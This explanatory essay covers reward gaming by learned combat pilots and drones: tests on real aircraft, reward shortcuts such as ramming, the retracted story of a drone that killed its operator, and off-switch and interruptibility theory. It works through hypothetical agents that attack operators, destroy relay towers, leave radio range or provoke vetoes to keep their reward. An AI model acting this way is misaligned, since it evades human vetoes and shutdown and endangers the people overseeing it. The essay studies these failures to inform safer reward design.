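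Both readings are probably partly right. The agent's fast and accurate aim would be valuable in a real aircraft if the sensors were good enough. But the simulator left out some of the risks of a head-on attack, so the results don't show whether such an attack is worth making. Heron won about 93 of every 100 decided fights against the other programs and lost 7. If, purely for illustration, a real aircraft would also have been lost to a collision, debris or enemy bullets in a quarter of those wins, the agent would lose about 30 aircraft for every 93 it destroyed. Its advantage would fall from 13 to one to about three to one. That ratio might be very good for a cheap drone but far too low for a jet with a person in it.

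Whether this was proxy gaming also depends on what DARPA wanted the score to represent. The head-on attack may work well if the aim is to destroy enemy aircraft with expendable machines. But DARPA also wanted software that pilots would trust to fly beside them, and Sandboxx News thought Heron's agent might be too aggressive to make a reasonable wingman. Pope and colleagues argue that their more cautious agent would suit missions where self-preservation matters most, though they had an interest in defending it after losing the final.

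A more realistic simulator could partly settle whether attacking head-on is a valid tactic. It would need bullets that take time to arrive, imperfect sensors, limited ammunition and a realistic penalty for collisions. If an agent trained in it still attacked head-on, the case for the tactic would be much stronger. If the agent chased its opponent's tail instead, Heron's agent had probably learned to exploit what the scoring rules left out.

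## Moving learned pilots from the simulator to real aircraft

Two years after the AlphaDogfight Trials, learned agents began flying a real fighter, the X-62A VISTA. The US Air Force Test Pilot School uses this two-seat F-16 to imitate the handling of other aircraft. According to The War Zone's *AI Is Now Dogfighting With Fighter Pilots In The Air*, agents can send it commands as if they were still controlling a simulated plane. This made it convenient for the next stage of Air Combat Evolution (ACE), the DARPA program that had run the trials.

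Edwards Air Force Base's *DoD artificial intelligence agents successfully pilot fighter jet* describes 12 flights between December 1 and 16, 2022. ACE's agents dogfought simulated opponents, while agents from the Air Force Research Laboratory fought simulated opponents at longer range. Lieutenant Colonel Ryan Hefron, who managed ACE, said in DARPA's *ACE Program’s AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023) that the team had no major problems but found some differences from the simulations.

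By September 2023 the X-62A had made 21 test flights, and the team had made over 100,000 lines of changes to flight-critical software, according to Kohler (2024), in *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning*. That month it fought a crewed F-16. The agents flew defensively at first, then attacked, and finally made nose-to-nose passes in which the aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour, just over a second from a collision if that was their combined speed.

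Officials would not say who won the dogfights, citing "national security", according to Breaking Defense's *In a ‘world first,’ DARPA project demonstrates AI dogfighting in real jet* (2024). Hefron argued that the question missed much of what the tests were for. In May 2024, *An AI-controlled fighter jet with the Air Force secretary onboard* (Copp, 2024) reported that some versions of the AI were already beating human pilots, but gave no scores. A co-founder of Shield AI, which had bought Heron Systems, told The War Zone that its agent won 99.9 percent of engagements, but did not say how many of those took place in the air.

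### Rules the simulated agents had not learned

A simulated F-16 can turn too hard without damage. Hefron said in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *First AI Dogfights Focus on Safety, Building for CCA Applications* that the early simulations had no rules on how "not to break the airplane." Defense News reported that the agents also had not yet learned weapons engagement zones or combat training rules, such as those against head-on gun attacks.

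Engineers added the missing rules to the agents' training and also wrote "safety trips", code outside the agents that keeps the aircraft within its permitted flight limits and helps it avoid the ground and other planes. Johns Hopkins APL built the software that connects the agents to the X-62A and included training rules and safety protocols in it. Shield AI's *Autonomy for the World* lists conditions for breaking off a fight, including a floor of 10,000 feet and a minimum separation of 1,000 feet, twice what Air Force rules normally require between crewed fighters. Safety pilots on board could also switch the agent off.

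The pilots never had to use their switch during the dogfights, and a speaker in DARPA's video said the campaign had no violations of the training rules. This is encouraging, but it doesn't show how well the agents had learned the rules. If a safety trip stops an aircraft from descending too far, nobody records a violation, even though the agent would have kept descending. Kohler reports on the pilots' switch but not on how often the safety software intervened.

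The sample is also small. If each flight had a one-in-ten chance of a violation, all 21 flights would still finish without one about 11 percent of the time. *Training Environment for High Performance Aircraft Reinforcement Learning* (Search, 2025) cites Air Force test guidance in which a risk counts as negligible at one in 10 million. Engineers also reprogrammed the agents almost daily, so the 21 flights did not all test the same software.

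Shield AI describes a fault that appeared only in flight. Pilots noticed that its agent closed in too aggressively for a gunshot and suggested a rule of thumb that limits closing speed based on distance to the target. After engineers added the rule to the training, both precision and safety improved.

The agent's aggressive approach was probably not specification gaming, although it looks a little like the close-range attacks that the contest's scoring had encouraged. Gaming would have raised the agent's score, but closing fast seems to have hurt its shooting as well as its safety. An aircraft 2,000 feet from its target has only four seconds to aim before it reaches the 1,000-foot limit if it closes at 250 feet per second, compared with 20 seconds at 50 feet per second. Shield AI attributes the problem to differences between simulation and flight. It has not published the reward function,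 so outsiders can't check whether the reward also favored closing fast.

### Have Remy and the varied simulator

In 2025, students at the Test Pilot School worked with Lockheed Martin on Have Remy, a project that trained agents to dodge missiles. Lockheed trained dozens of agents in simple simulations with randomly varied conditions, according to *Aerospace America*. The best ones moved on to more realistic simulators, and at least five flew on the X-62A during about six flights that fall. Lockheed Martin's *Flying Tactical AI From Classroom to Cockpit* (2026) reports more than 100 test points.

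The method, known as domain randomization, is meant to stop an agent from relying on the quirks of one simulator. Engineers don't know exactly how the real aircraft and missile will behave, so they train the agent across many possible versions. If training uses version *i* of the simulator a fraction *p<sub>i</sub>* of the time, and a policy π scores *J<sub>i</sub>*(π) in that version, training raises the average

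*J*(π) = Σ *p<sub>i</sub>* *J<sub>i</sub>*(π).

Suppose one simulator makes missiles turn too slowly, and a last-second swerve works well only against slow-turning missiles. The survival chances below are invented.

| Maneuver | Slow-turning missile | Fast-turning missile | Average, half of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last-second swerve | 95% | 40% | 67.5% |
| Early hard turn | 75% | 75% | 75% |

An agent that trains only against slow missiles learns the swerve. Training on an equal mix favors the early turn, which is much safer if the real missile turns fast. But if more than about 64 percent of the simulations have slow missiles, the swerve still does better on average.

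Varying the simulator does not correct the reward function, because the same reward applies in every version. In one Have Remy flight, an agent made a left turn by banking right and pushing the nose away from the crew's heads, instead of banking left and pulling. The crew floated out of their seats. First Lieutenant James Wang, who was on board one of the flights, called it "extremely nauseating". If the reward counted only survival and the limits of the airframe, varying the simulator would not have discouraged the maneuver. For an aircraft without a crew, it may be a good maneuver that human pilots dislike.

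Lockheed also tested software that monitors whether an agent behaves in the air as it did in simulation. That should help engineers find faults in the simulator. But if an agent learned to game its score in the simulator and then did the same thing in flight, the software would detect no difference.

Each run ended when the missile hit or missed, or when the agent exceeded a safety limit. Participants said they were testing whether behavior carried over from simulation to flight, not whether the agents escaped every missile, and they agreed that it did carry over. Some scenarios left no way to escape. Defense One's *Air Force test pilots used tactical AI to evade a missile* (2026) quotes a Lockheed executive who said the aircraft had responded in a way that would keep the pilot alive. The missile was simulated, so that claim depends on how well the software modeled it.

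### Real sensors and real targets

In the X-62A, as in the 2020 contest, the ACE agents did not have to find their opponent. According to Search, the data they received about it may amount to fewer than 100 numbers, whereas a fighter's sensors may produce megabits per second. Later tests removed some of this help.

In May and June 2025, Centaur, an agent that the German company Helsing (2025) trained through reinforcement learning by having agents practice against each other, controlled Saab's Gripen E fighter on three flights. It flew the aircraft in long-range combat and told the pilot when to fire. Airframer reports that the Gripen's own sensors tracked the target and that the third flight varied the speeds, angles and starting positions. In August 2026, Lockheed Martin's *Skunk Works® Advances Sensor-Powered AI Fighter Intercept* (2026) announced that the X-62A had used infrared sensor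 data to intercept a live T-38 jet 27 times in eight flights. The company did not say how many attempts failed.

The public evidence about how designers wrote the objective is better for a much smaller aircraft. Van Hamersveld, Smeur and Kriachko (2026, *Autonomous fixed-wing interception using reinforcement learning*) built a cheap interceptor from a hobby airframe, as a prototype of a weapon against Shahed-type attack drones, and flew it successfully against maneuvering drones. During training they added camera noise, delays and periods when the simulated detector lost the target, because real image recognition has these faults.

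Learning covers only part of each system.

| Test | What the learned agent did | What remained outside it |
|---|---|---|
| X-62A dogfights, 2023 | Commanded stick, rudder and throttle | Flight control system, safety trips, safety pilots |
| Gripen E, 2025 | Maneuvered and cued shots | Target tracking by the aircraft's sensors, the pilot's decision to fire |
| X-62A intercepts, 2026 | Flew into position to intercept | Infrared target tracking |
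| Small interceptor, 2026 | Commanded throttle and control surfaces | Image detector, a mathematical filter that estimates the target's position and speed |

The interceptor's designers tried to train the agent directly on the detector's output, without the filter, but it did not learn to intercept. This result is a reason to expect systems to combine learned and hand-written parts for some time. In such a system, a learned pilot can follow its objective well and still chase the wrong object if the detector misidentifies it.

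### Exploits that designers expected

Published reward functions for air combat contain terms that are best explained as protection against specific shortcuts. For example, van Hamersveld and colleagues gave their interceptor small rewards for approaching the target and keeping it in the middle of the picture. An agent could collect these rewards by following the target without ever hitting it. To prevent this, they made the reward for interception proportional to the time left.

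The arithmetic is simple if later rewards count as much as earlier ones. Let following the target earn *s* per time step, and let interception earn *c* for each step left. With *T* steps left, intercepting now earns *cT*. Following for *n* steps and then intercepting earns

*sn* + *c*(*T* − *n*) = *cT* + (*s* − *c*)*n*.

Waiting benefits the agent only if *s* is greater than *c*. This would not hold for a fixed bonus, because the agent could collect the small rewards first and the bonus at the end.

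In *An Imitative Reinforcement Learning Framework for Autonomous Dogfight*, Li, Zuo and colleagues (2024) expected another shortcut, ramming the opponent. Their simulated aircraft carried one missile and earned 800 points if the missile hit the opponent, but no final reward for destroying it by ramming. The agent still learned to ram as well as to use the missile.

The formulas suggest why. On every time step the agent loses points in proportion to its distance from the opponent and the angle between its path and the opponent. Both losses are zero when it flies straight into the other aircraft. An agent that trails 1,000 meters behind, pointing at its opponent, loses 0.1 points per step, or 150 over a fight of 1,500 steps. If it rams after 300 steps, and the fight ends there as it does after a missile hit, it loses only 30. Ramming earns no points but avoids losing 120, so it would be worse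 than trailing only if the penalty for it were larger than 120 points.

Withholding the reward was still useful, because a missile hit remained worth far more. In the best results, the trained agent's missile hit every opponent that flew straight or weaved, and 96.5 percent of those that circled. The agent probably fell back on ramming when it had missed or had not yet learned to shoot.

Another shortcut is to fire extra missiles. *BVR Sim* (Sun and Tan, 2026) presents a simulator for long-range combat that includes penalties for launching missiles and for duplicate launches. If each missile has an independent 60 percent chance of hitting, a second one raises the chance of a kill from 60 to 84 percent, so an agent with no launch penalty will fire it. If a kill is worth 1 point, a penalty above 0.24 points stops the second shot. But a commander might want two missiles fired at a bomber about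 to reach a city, and a fixed penalty is the same for that bomber as for a decoy.

Designers also penalize leaving the battle. *Coordinated Strategies in Realistic Air Combat by Hierarchical Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) deducts 5 points from one of its policies for crashing, leaving the map or being shot down, and 0.1 for each shot. Dharna and colleagues recount a case that shows why boundaries matter. Researchers were training teams of agents to fight small battles in the computer game StarCraft II, and the rewards were rising as they had hoped. But the agents had learned to walk out of the combat area, which triggered a built-in script that fought for them.

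Safety systems on an aircraft could create a similar opportunity. If breaking a safety limit ended a training run without a penalty, an agent about to be hit by a missile would score higher by breaking the limit than by continuing to evade. No public source reports that this happened in Have Remy, and a large enough penalty would prevent it.

These reward terms reflect behavior that designers worried about but had not necessarily seen. Designers may have included some terms mainly to speed up learning. For example, Li and colleagues say their small penalty for launching a missile helps the agent explore effectively.

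### Has a learned pilot gamed its objective in flight?

No public account of these flights documents specification gaming in the air. The closest cases are the agent that closed in too fast and the one that pushed into a nauseating turn, but neither account shows that the behavior raised a score at the expense of what the designers wanted.

The absence of a documented case of gaming is only weak evidence that it hasn't happened. To recognize gaming, an outsider would need to know the reward function, what the aircraft did and what its designers intended. For the X-62A, the public knows something about the aircraft's behavior and the designers' intent, but almost nothing about the reward function. Many of the details come from companies that sell the technology, which have little reason to publicize an embarrassing failure. Developers also remove poor agents in simulation before anyone flies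 them, as Have Remy did when it reduced dozens to a handful. This is good engineering, but it means any gaming would mostly occur where outsiders can't see it.

The X-62A's fights in September 2023 involved a real aircraft and a real human opponent, but software still determined whether a shot would have hit, using simulated weapons models that APL had written for the tests. An agent could exploit an error in such a model while flying safely, and the safety pilots would have no reason to intervene.

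## The 2023 story of the drone that attacked its operator

The best-known account of a learned agent gaming a lethal objective describes a simulation that, according to the US Air Force, never took place. Colonel Tucker Hamilton told the story at a Royal Aeronautical Society conference held in London on May 23 and 24, 2023. Hamilton, a test pilot, was the Air Force's chief of AI test and operations and commanded a group at Eglin Air Force Base in Florida, where the Air Force tests advanced drones.

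The public learned of the talk from the Society's conference summary, Robinson and Bridgewater's *Highlights from the RAeS Future Combat Air & Space Capabilities Summit* (2023). Hamilton's part appears under the heading "AI – is Skynet here already?", a reference to the military computer system that attacks humanity in the *Terminator* films. He warned that AI is easy to deceive and finds highly unexpected strategies for reaching its goal, and gave an example.

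In the example, a drone had to find and destroy surface-to-air missile sites, and a human operator made the final decision on each attack. "We were training it in simulation," Hamilton said. The drone earned points for destroying missile sites, but the operator sometimes vetoed an attack on a site that the drone had correctly identified, so the drone killed the operator. The trainers then added a penalty for killing the operator, and the drone destroyed the communications tower that the operator used to send vetoes.

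### Headlines and a retraction

Vice, Insider and Fox News picked up the story on Thursday, June 1. According to Channel 4, Vice's article about a drone that "goes rogue" drew tens of thousands of social media interactions within hours. The next day, Air Force spokesperson Ann Stefanek denied that the service had run any such simulation. In Air Force Times' *Air Force official's musings on rogue drone targeting humans go viral* (2023), she calls the story "a hypothetical thought experiment" and suggests that people took Hamilton's remarks out of context.

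The Society corrected its summary the same day. Hamilton said he "mis-spoke" and had been describing a thought experiment from outside the military. He said the Air Force had not tested any armed AI in this way, "real or simulated", and would not need to run the experiment to see that the outcome was plausible.

The two explanations aren't fully consistent. "We were training it in simulation" sounds like a report of something that happened, and more context would help only if Hamilton had introduced the story as hypothetical. He may have told a thought experiment in the past tense. Jack Shanahan, a retired general and the first director of the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, says in DefenseScoop's *What the Pentagon can learn from the saga of the rogue AI-enabled* (2023) that when he heard the remarks, he thought Hamilton was describing a scenario that a group had talked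 through around a table.

Hamilton was the only source for the claim that the test had happened, and he withdrew it himself. The War Zone's *Air Force Colonel Now Says Drone That Turned On Its Operator Was A "Thought Experiment"* pointed out that spokespeople at headquarters might not know about an obscure test at Eglin, so some doubt about the Air Force's denial was reasonable at first. Full Fact's *The US Air Force has denied that an AI-powered drone 'attacked' operators* (2023) could not verify every simulation the Air Force had run, but found no evidence that this one had occurred. It also had no information about who outside the military had devised the thought experiment.

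### What a real training run would need

Hamilton said the drone "started realising" that the operator was in its way. Reinforcement learning can produce a drone that attacks its operator without realising anything, because training makes actions that earn points more likely. But this would happen only if the simulation met several conditions, and a careful designer could prevent each of those in the table.

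| Condition | How a designer could prevent it | How it could happen by oversight |
|---|---|---|
| The operator and the tower are objects on the simulated map | Generate vetoes in code, with no operator on the map | The team reuses a large combat simulator that already contains friendly bases and radio masts |
| The drone's weapons can hit them | Block every shot at a friendly position | The team wants the drone to learn to avoid friendly fire, so it allows such shots and deducts points |
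| Destroying them stops the vetoes | Deliver vetoes whatever happens on the map | The team models the radio link realistically |
| The drone may attack if it hears nothing | Require approval for every attack | The drone has to keep working when the enemy jams its radio |
| A kill earns points whether or not the operator approved it | Award points only for approved kills | Someone wrote the scoring rule before the team added vetoes |

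The operator must also veto some attacks during training, since otherwise the drone would gain nothing by removing the operator. There is good reason to include vetoes, because a drone trained without them would be poorly prepared for one in war.

Hamilton's version leaves out what the drone may do when the operator is silent. According to the Society's summary, the human gave the final "go/no go". If the drone needed a "go" for every attack, killing the operator would stop it from ever scoring again, because nobody would be left to approve its attacks. The story makes sense only if the drone may attack unless it receives a veto.

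The story also requires a veto that protects missile sites but not the operator. A drone free to fire at anything could ignore the veto and destroy the site, so it would have no reason to attack its own side. The War Zone asked whether a system that needed human approval for lethal strikes had been able to rewrite its own parameters, but the story does not require that. Engineers might write a lock that takes a list of suspected missile sites and blocks fire only on those the operator rejects. The operator's position would never be on the list, so the lock would not cover it.

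Small differences in the scoring rule matter too. If a designer withholds points for vetoed kills instead of rewarding only approved ones, every kill after the operator's death would earn points, because a dead operator can't veto anything.

Finally, the drone needs enough trials to learn that attacking the operator raises its score. Suppose, using invented numbers, that early in training, when it fires almost at random, it kills the operator in one run out of 2,000, and that in 30 percent of those runs it goes on to destroy a site the operator would have vetoed. Killing the operator would then raise its score in 150 out of a million runs, or about one in 6,700. That may or may not be enough, because many other things also affect the score, and a learning method can easily miss an effect that rare.

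Distance could make the discovery much less likely. Another speaker at the same conference explained that the crews of Protector, a new British drone, would work from a base in England. If the simulated operator were that far from the battlefield, a drone firing at random would probably never hit the operator, though the tower might be closer. An agent that could already reason about how it received its orders would not need to find the link by chance, but Hamilton described a drone that learned from points.

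### Would anyone build it this way?

Preventing any one of these conditions would stop the drone from learning to attack its operator, so a competent team would have many chances to avoid the problem. If the team considered whether to reward unapproved kills, it would almost certainly decide not to, and blocking shots at the operator is an obvious precaution.

But the oversights are not independent. A team preparing a drone for a battlefield full of jamming has good reasons to put friendly bases on the map, make the radio link breakable and let the drone attack when it receives no signal, because each choice makes the simulation more realistic. The outcome in the story would then require only a careless scoring rule and a penalty where there should have been a prohibition.

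The attack on the tower requires a further mistake by the trainers, who penalize the drone for killing its operator but change nothing else. The aviation blog Fear of Landing points out in *Be Nice to Your Drone* that this penalty does not change the underlying objective, since the drone still earns its points by destroying missile sites. A good engineer who had seen the first failure would ask what else the drone could destroy to block the operator's veto. But designers often fix bad rewards one failure at a time, as the designer of the Pokémon agent that stopped to watch the water did, and they could easily overlook a radio mast.

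The War Zone also asked why the drone merely lost points for attacking its own side, when engineers could have ruled out such attacks with geofencing, a software-enforced boundary. Seven weeks after the headlines, engineers at Eglin tested such a boundary. Sandboxx's *Complete the mission or follow the rules?* describes how they programmed a small drone, the Osprey MK III, to fly out of its permitted airspace. Whenever it neared the edge, watchdog software between the drone's autonomy and its controls took over and sent it back to a set point.

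Sandboxx credited the drone's AI with the right decision, but the watchdog had overridden the AI. The test, five flights totaling 2.7 hours, shows that a watchdog can stop a violation that engineers have scripted. Stopping a learned agent that earned points for getting past the watchdog would be harder, because training would reinforce exploiting any gap it found. The watchdog also enforced a limit on where the drone flew, and a drone can hit a tower from inside its permitted airspace.

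### What the experts made of it

Shanahan told DefenseScoop that the events could not have happened as Hamilton described them, and that the Pentagon's review of autonomous weapons "would have caught anything like this." He is probably right about the events, because Hamilton's description leaves out too much for the system to work. His confidence in the review is harder to assess, because there was no system to review. Reviewers would also need to know how the drone earned points, since a drone that was rarely vetoed in tests might look obedient.

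The story is relevant to real weapons even if it describes a badly built simulation, because a learned agent gets its behavior from the simulation and the scoring rule. If both are faulty and nobody notices, the faults go into the weapon. Emelia Probasco, a former Navy officer at Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, said her first reaction was "this is why we test and why we test in a simulation". When a drone kills a simulated operator, its designers can learn from the failure without anyone being hurt.

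Paul Scharre, who helped write the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons, was skeptical of the story but recognized the kind of behavior. He said that when reinforcement learning agents do surprising things, it is more often because they took their directions literally or found a "hack" in the reward than because they understood the situation and turned on their controllers, which is rare. His example was a program that learned to play Tetris and paused the game just before the last brick fell, so it never lost.

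Like the drone in the story, the Tetris program blocked the event that would have stopped it, and it did so without knowing anything about who had built the game. But the program could pause by pressing one button, and the benefit came immediately. The drone would have to find the tower, aim at it and hit it, perhaps long before any veto arrived. The Tetris case therefore makes the drone's behavior more believable, but it doesn't show how often training would produce it. The claim that a reward for completing a mission gives an agent a reason to resist a veto needs a separate argument, which researchers have worked out mathematically.

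Michael Horowitz, then a Pentagon official who had helped to revise the same policy, said the thought experiment should increase confidence in the department because it showed people thinking about safety before they had built a simulation. That is a generous reading, since Hamilton said the story came from outside the military. The story is decent evidence that one senior tester took the problem seriously, but not that the Air Force designs its reward functions carefully. The Air Force did not grant DefenseScoop's request to interview Hamilton.

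### Why people believed it

Some commentators thought the episode revealed more about the public than about weapons. The story appeared during a wave of anxiety about AI. In March 2023 an open letter from the Future of Life Institute had warned of profound risks to humanity. Scharre thought that a year earlier Hamilton's remarks might have interested only a few specialists. Stratton and Kehrt, reporting for The War Horse, recall that social media was full of references to Skynet. In *At Altitude*, an Air Force magazine's introduction to a later interview with Hamilton, Eddins blames popular portrayals of AI for many preconceptions about its military use.

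Films surely helped the story spread, and the Society's own heading mentioned Skynet, the AI in *The Terminator*. Readers also had ordinary reasons to believe the story. The officer in charge of the Air Force's AI testing had said "we were training it", and a respected professional body had published his words. But the specialists DefenseScoop interviewed were skeptical from the start, partly because the drone's behavior did not sound like the failures they knew.

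The correction did not reach everyone. On the day Hamilton withdrew the claim, an Instagram video presented the simulation as real. *U.S. Air Force didn't conduct AI simulation in which military drone killed* (Tuquero, 2023) rated the video false. Shanahan thought the retraction made no difference to people who already distrusted the military, because they concluded that the incident could have happened anyway.

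Those people had a point, though perhaps for the wrong reason. The retraction removes the only evidence that a drone ever behaved this way, and any indication of how easily training produces such behavior, so it is a mistake to cite the story as an experiment. But the argument about incentives doesn't depend on an experiment. If an agent earns points for kills and a veto would deny it a kill, it can gain by preventing the veto, provided it has the means and nothing else in its objective or software stops it. Hamilton limited himself to this argument in his correction, calling the outcome plausible without estimating how likely it was.

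### Hamilton's later comments

Hamilton later spoke about AI in a more reassuring tone in an interview after the July 2023 flight of another experimental drone. The interview was for *Behind the Wings*, the podcast of the aviation museum Wings Over the Rockies. The museum's summary mentions a "Hollywood Bias" that makes AI seem scarier than it is, and describes AI as software and math that has to follow very narrow rules set by people. That description also fits his earlier story, in which the drone followed the rules its trainers had set, but those rules awarded points for the wrong thing.

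He later left the Air Force. In *Will AI replace fighter pilots?*, a podcast interview from that period, Davies spends nearly eight minutes on a "Thought Exercise Presentation" and then asks how to ensure that an AI drone doesn't hit a bus.

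## Why a reward for completing the mission works against recall and veto

The argument still holds despite Hamilton's retraction. Suppose a drone has ten targets worth 10 points each, and its operator vetoes three of them. The drone earns 70 points if it obeys, but 100 if the vetoes never reach it and it attacks all ten. Reinforcement learning therefore favors any behavior that keeps the vetoes from arriving, as long as the drone loses fewer than 30 points in fuel, time or missed shots by doing so.

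A reward for completing the mission gives a weapon an incentive to avoid recall even when it has no reason to preserve itself. A munition that destroys itself on impact, for example, still loses the points for the hit if it is recalled. A more careful operator also strengthens the incentive to avoid vetoes, because refusing six targets instead of three doubles what the drone can gain by avoiding them.

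Designers can try to use a penalty to remove the gain from blocking vetoes. In an invented example, a drone averages 70 points if it obeys vetoes, but earns 100 if it destroys the radio mast that carries them and then completes its mission. A 20-point penalty for destroying the mast still leaves it with 80. The penalty must exceed 30 points to deter the drone, or 60 if the simulator detects the act only half the time. Setting the penalty at 1,000 would avoid such calculations, but it would still apply only to the acts the designer listed.

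| Behavior | Points for targets | Cost or penalty | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obey the vetoes | 70 | 0 | 70 |
| Attack the operator | 100 | 1,000 | −900 |
| Destroy the radio mast | 100 | 1,000 | −900 |
| Fly behind a ridge that blocks the signal | 100 | 5 | 95 |
| Strike before the operator can decide | 100 | 15 | 85 |

An engineer watching the simulation might mistake the last two behaviors for good tactics, since pilots also fly behind ridges to hide from radar and strike quickly to surprise the enemy. If the engineer penalizes flying behind ridges, striking quickly becomes the drone's best choice. A penalty for any loss of contact would cover more cases, but it would also punish the drone when the enemy jams its radio. The drone might then learn to avoid the jammed areas where its commander needs it most.

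### Paying for vetoed targets

Another approach is to give the drone credit for the points it would have earned from each vetoed target. The effect depends heavily on the size of the credit. With full credit, obeying earns 70 + 30 = 100, so the drone gains nothing by avoiding the vetoes.

| Credit per vetoed target | Obey three vetoes | Avoid all vetoes | Provoke ten vetoes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70 | 100 | 0 |
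| 8 | 94 | 100 | 80 |
| 10 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 12 | 106 | 100 | 120 |

If the drone gets 12 points for each vetoed attack, it does best when its operator vetoes everything. It could provoke vetoes by proposing each attack at the worst moment, such as when a bus is passing. Even a credit of 10 is too high if the drone sometimes misses. A drone that hits 80 percent of the time averages 8 points per attack, so it gains an average of 2 points whenever the operator vetoes one. If the drone can nominate its own targets, it can also earn credit by nominating buses, although destroying a bus would have earned it nothing. The credit has to match what the drone would have earned from each target, which is hard to work out for a strike that never happened.

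Even a correct credit only makes the drone indifferent. Training gives it no reason to stay within radio range, so it will take a route out of range if that saves a little fuel. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes a similar limit in earlier work by Nate Soares and others, who tried to modify an agent's objective so that it would accept being switched off but otherwise behave as before. At best, they could make it indifferent between disabling its off switch and switching itself off.

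### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues wanted to give a machine a positive reason to keep its off switch. They proposed that it pursue whatever the human values while remaining unsure what that is. In their game, a robot considers an action worth *U* to the human, where *U* may be positive or negative. The robot can act at once, switch itself off (worth 0), or announce its plan and wait for the human to let it proceed or switch it off.

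Suppose a robot assigns a 70 percent chance to a strike being worth +10 and a 30 percent chance to it being worth −20. Acting alone is worth 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 20 = 1 on average. A human who knows the strike's value will allow it if it is worth +10 and stop it if it is worth −20, so waiting for the human is worth 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 0 = 7 on average. The robot therefore gains an average of 6 points by leaving the off switch alone.

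In general, if the human lets an action worth *U* go ahead with probability *π*(*U*), the robot's incentive to wait is

*Δ* = E[*π*(*U*) *U*] − max{E[*U*], 0},

where E stands for the average over the robot's beliefs. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that *Δ* is never negative if the human always decides correctly, and that it is positive if the robot thinks *U* could be either above or below zero.

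The drone with ten targets gets no such benefit, because its score counts every target as +10 and a veto cannot change that. A learned agent of this kind treats a veto like bad weather, as a chance event that prevents some strikes. If the human in the game allowed 70 percent of strikes at random, waiting would be worth 0.7 × 1 = 0.7, less than acting alone. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that a robot never strictly prefers to wait if it treats the human's decision as random.

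The advantage of waiting also shrinks as the robot becomes more certain. The last column of the table below assumes that the human is wrong equally often about good and bad strikes.

| Robot's belief that the strike is good | Acting alone | Waiting for a human who never errs | Human error rate above which acting alone is better |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 1 | 7 | 46% |
| 95% | 8.5 | 9.5 | 9.5% |
| 99% | 9.7 | 9.9 | 2% |
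| 100% | 10 | 10 | 0% |

A robot that is nearly sure has little to learn from the human and can lose a good strike to the human's mistake. Sometimes it is right to act on this. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car whose only passenger is a toddler, who shouldn't have an off switch. They also derive a formula for the case in which the robot's beliefs about *U* follow a normal distribution with mean *μ* and variance *σ*²:

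*Δ* = *σ*² E[*π*′(*U*)] − |*μ*| Pr(*C*).

The first term is large when the robot is uncertain and the human's approval rises steeply with the value of the action. The second term is what the robot would lose if the human overruled its best guess at random, where Pr(*C*) is the probability that the human overrules that guess.

For a weapon, the worst combination is unjustified confidence and an overloaded operator. Suppose a good strike is worth 10, a bad one −20, and no strike 0. A drone's software gives each strike a 99 percent chance of being good, but only 70 percent are, and an operator watching grainy video gets one decision in ten wrong. The software calculates that acting alone is worth 9.7 on average and waiting for the operator is worth 8.9, so the drone acts. At the true rate of 70 percent, acting alone is worth 1 and waiting is worth 5.7. If an enemy can forge vetoes, the case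 for deferring to the operator is weaker still, because a veto that may be fake carries less information.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that making the robot too uncertain makes it ineffective, and that the loss grows when it has more actions to choose from. Their game also assumes that the robot can learn only from the human. With other sources of information, the robot might disable the switch, learn what it needed elsewhere and then decide for itself. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) calls the original game's assumptions about the robot's beliefs and the human's errors typically unrealistic. It solves the game for any pattern of beliefs and errors and finds that the robot's choice depends on only five statistics.

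Waiting has no penalty in the game, but it could kill a ship's crew when a missile is seconds away. In the strike example, a delay that loses more than 6 points removes the advantage of waiting. A more basic difference is that the robot in the game aims to maximize what the human values, while a drone that earns points for kills does not. Doubt about whether an object is a launcher could make such a drone more cautious, but would not make its objective depend on whether its operator wants the launcher destroyed.

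### Training an agent to ignore interruptions

Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong took a different approach in 2016. They wanted agents to be safely interruptible, meaning they learn neither to seek nor to avoid interruptions. Whether an agent learns to avoid its operator depends partly on how its training method handles experience that the operator has altered.

In a hypothetical case, a drone approaches a site where it can attack and earn 10 points, or turn away and earn nothing. In half the runs, the operator takes over and turns it away. The learning method Sarsa values the approach by what the drone did next, including what the operator made it do, so the value settles near 5. Q-learning uses the best action available, so its value stays at 10. If there is also a route outside radio range, worth 8 because the drone has a poorer view of its target, a drone trained with Sarsa will favor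 that route, since 8 is more than 5. A drone trained with Q-learning will stay where the operator can reach it.

*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic et al., 2017) describes Q-learning as safely interruptible if an interruption overrides the agent's action. Sarsa is not safely interruptible, nor are policy-gradient methods, which adjust the policy directly, although a simple modification sometimes fixes them. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues add that Orseau and Armstrong's result requires limits on how often interruptions occur, because if the operator turned the drone away every time, the drone could never learn the value of an attack.

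How a veto works therefore matters. If the drone decides to attack and a lock blocks its shot, it learns from an attack that earned no reward. If this happens half the time, even Q-learning would value the attack at 5 and favor the route out of range. An engineer could make this mistake without changing the reward function.

Leike and colleagues at the AI company DeepMind tested two learning methods of the time, A2C and Rainbow, in small worlds resembling board games. In one, an agent had to walk down a corridor to a goal worth 50 points, losing a point for every step. One square in the corridor had a 50 percent chance of stopping the agent for the rest of the run, which could last up to 100 steps. The agent could disable the interruption by taking a longer path over a button.

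If the direct path took 8 steps and the detour 14, an uninterrupted agent would earn 42 points by the direct path and an interrupted one would lose 100, for an average of −29. The detour would earn 36 every time. (The path lengths are invented, but the rewards are those of the test.) The researchers wanted the agent to ignore the button, so they also gave it a hidden score that counted only the runs without an interruption. The direct path would score 42 on that measure and the detour 36.

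In the tests with hidden scores, both methods learned to collect the visible reward quite well but did badly on what the researchers wanted. Leike and colleagues had expected this, since neither method had a way to take a hidden score into account. The agents were simple and their worlds tiny, so the tests show that ordinary training can fail in this way but not how often it would in a combat simulation.

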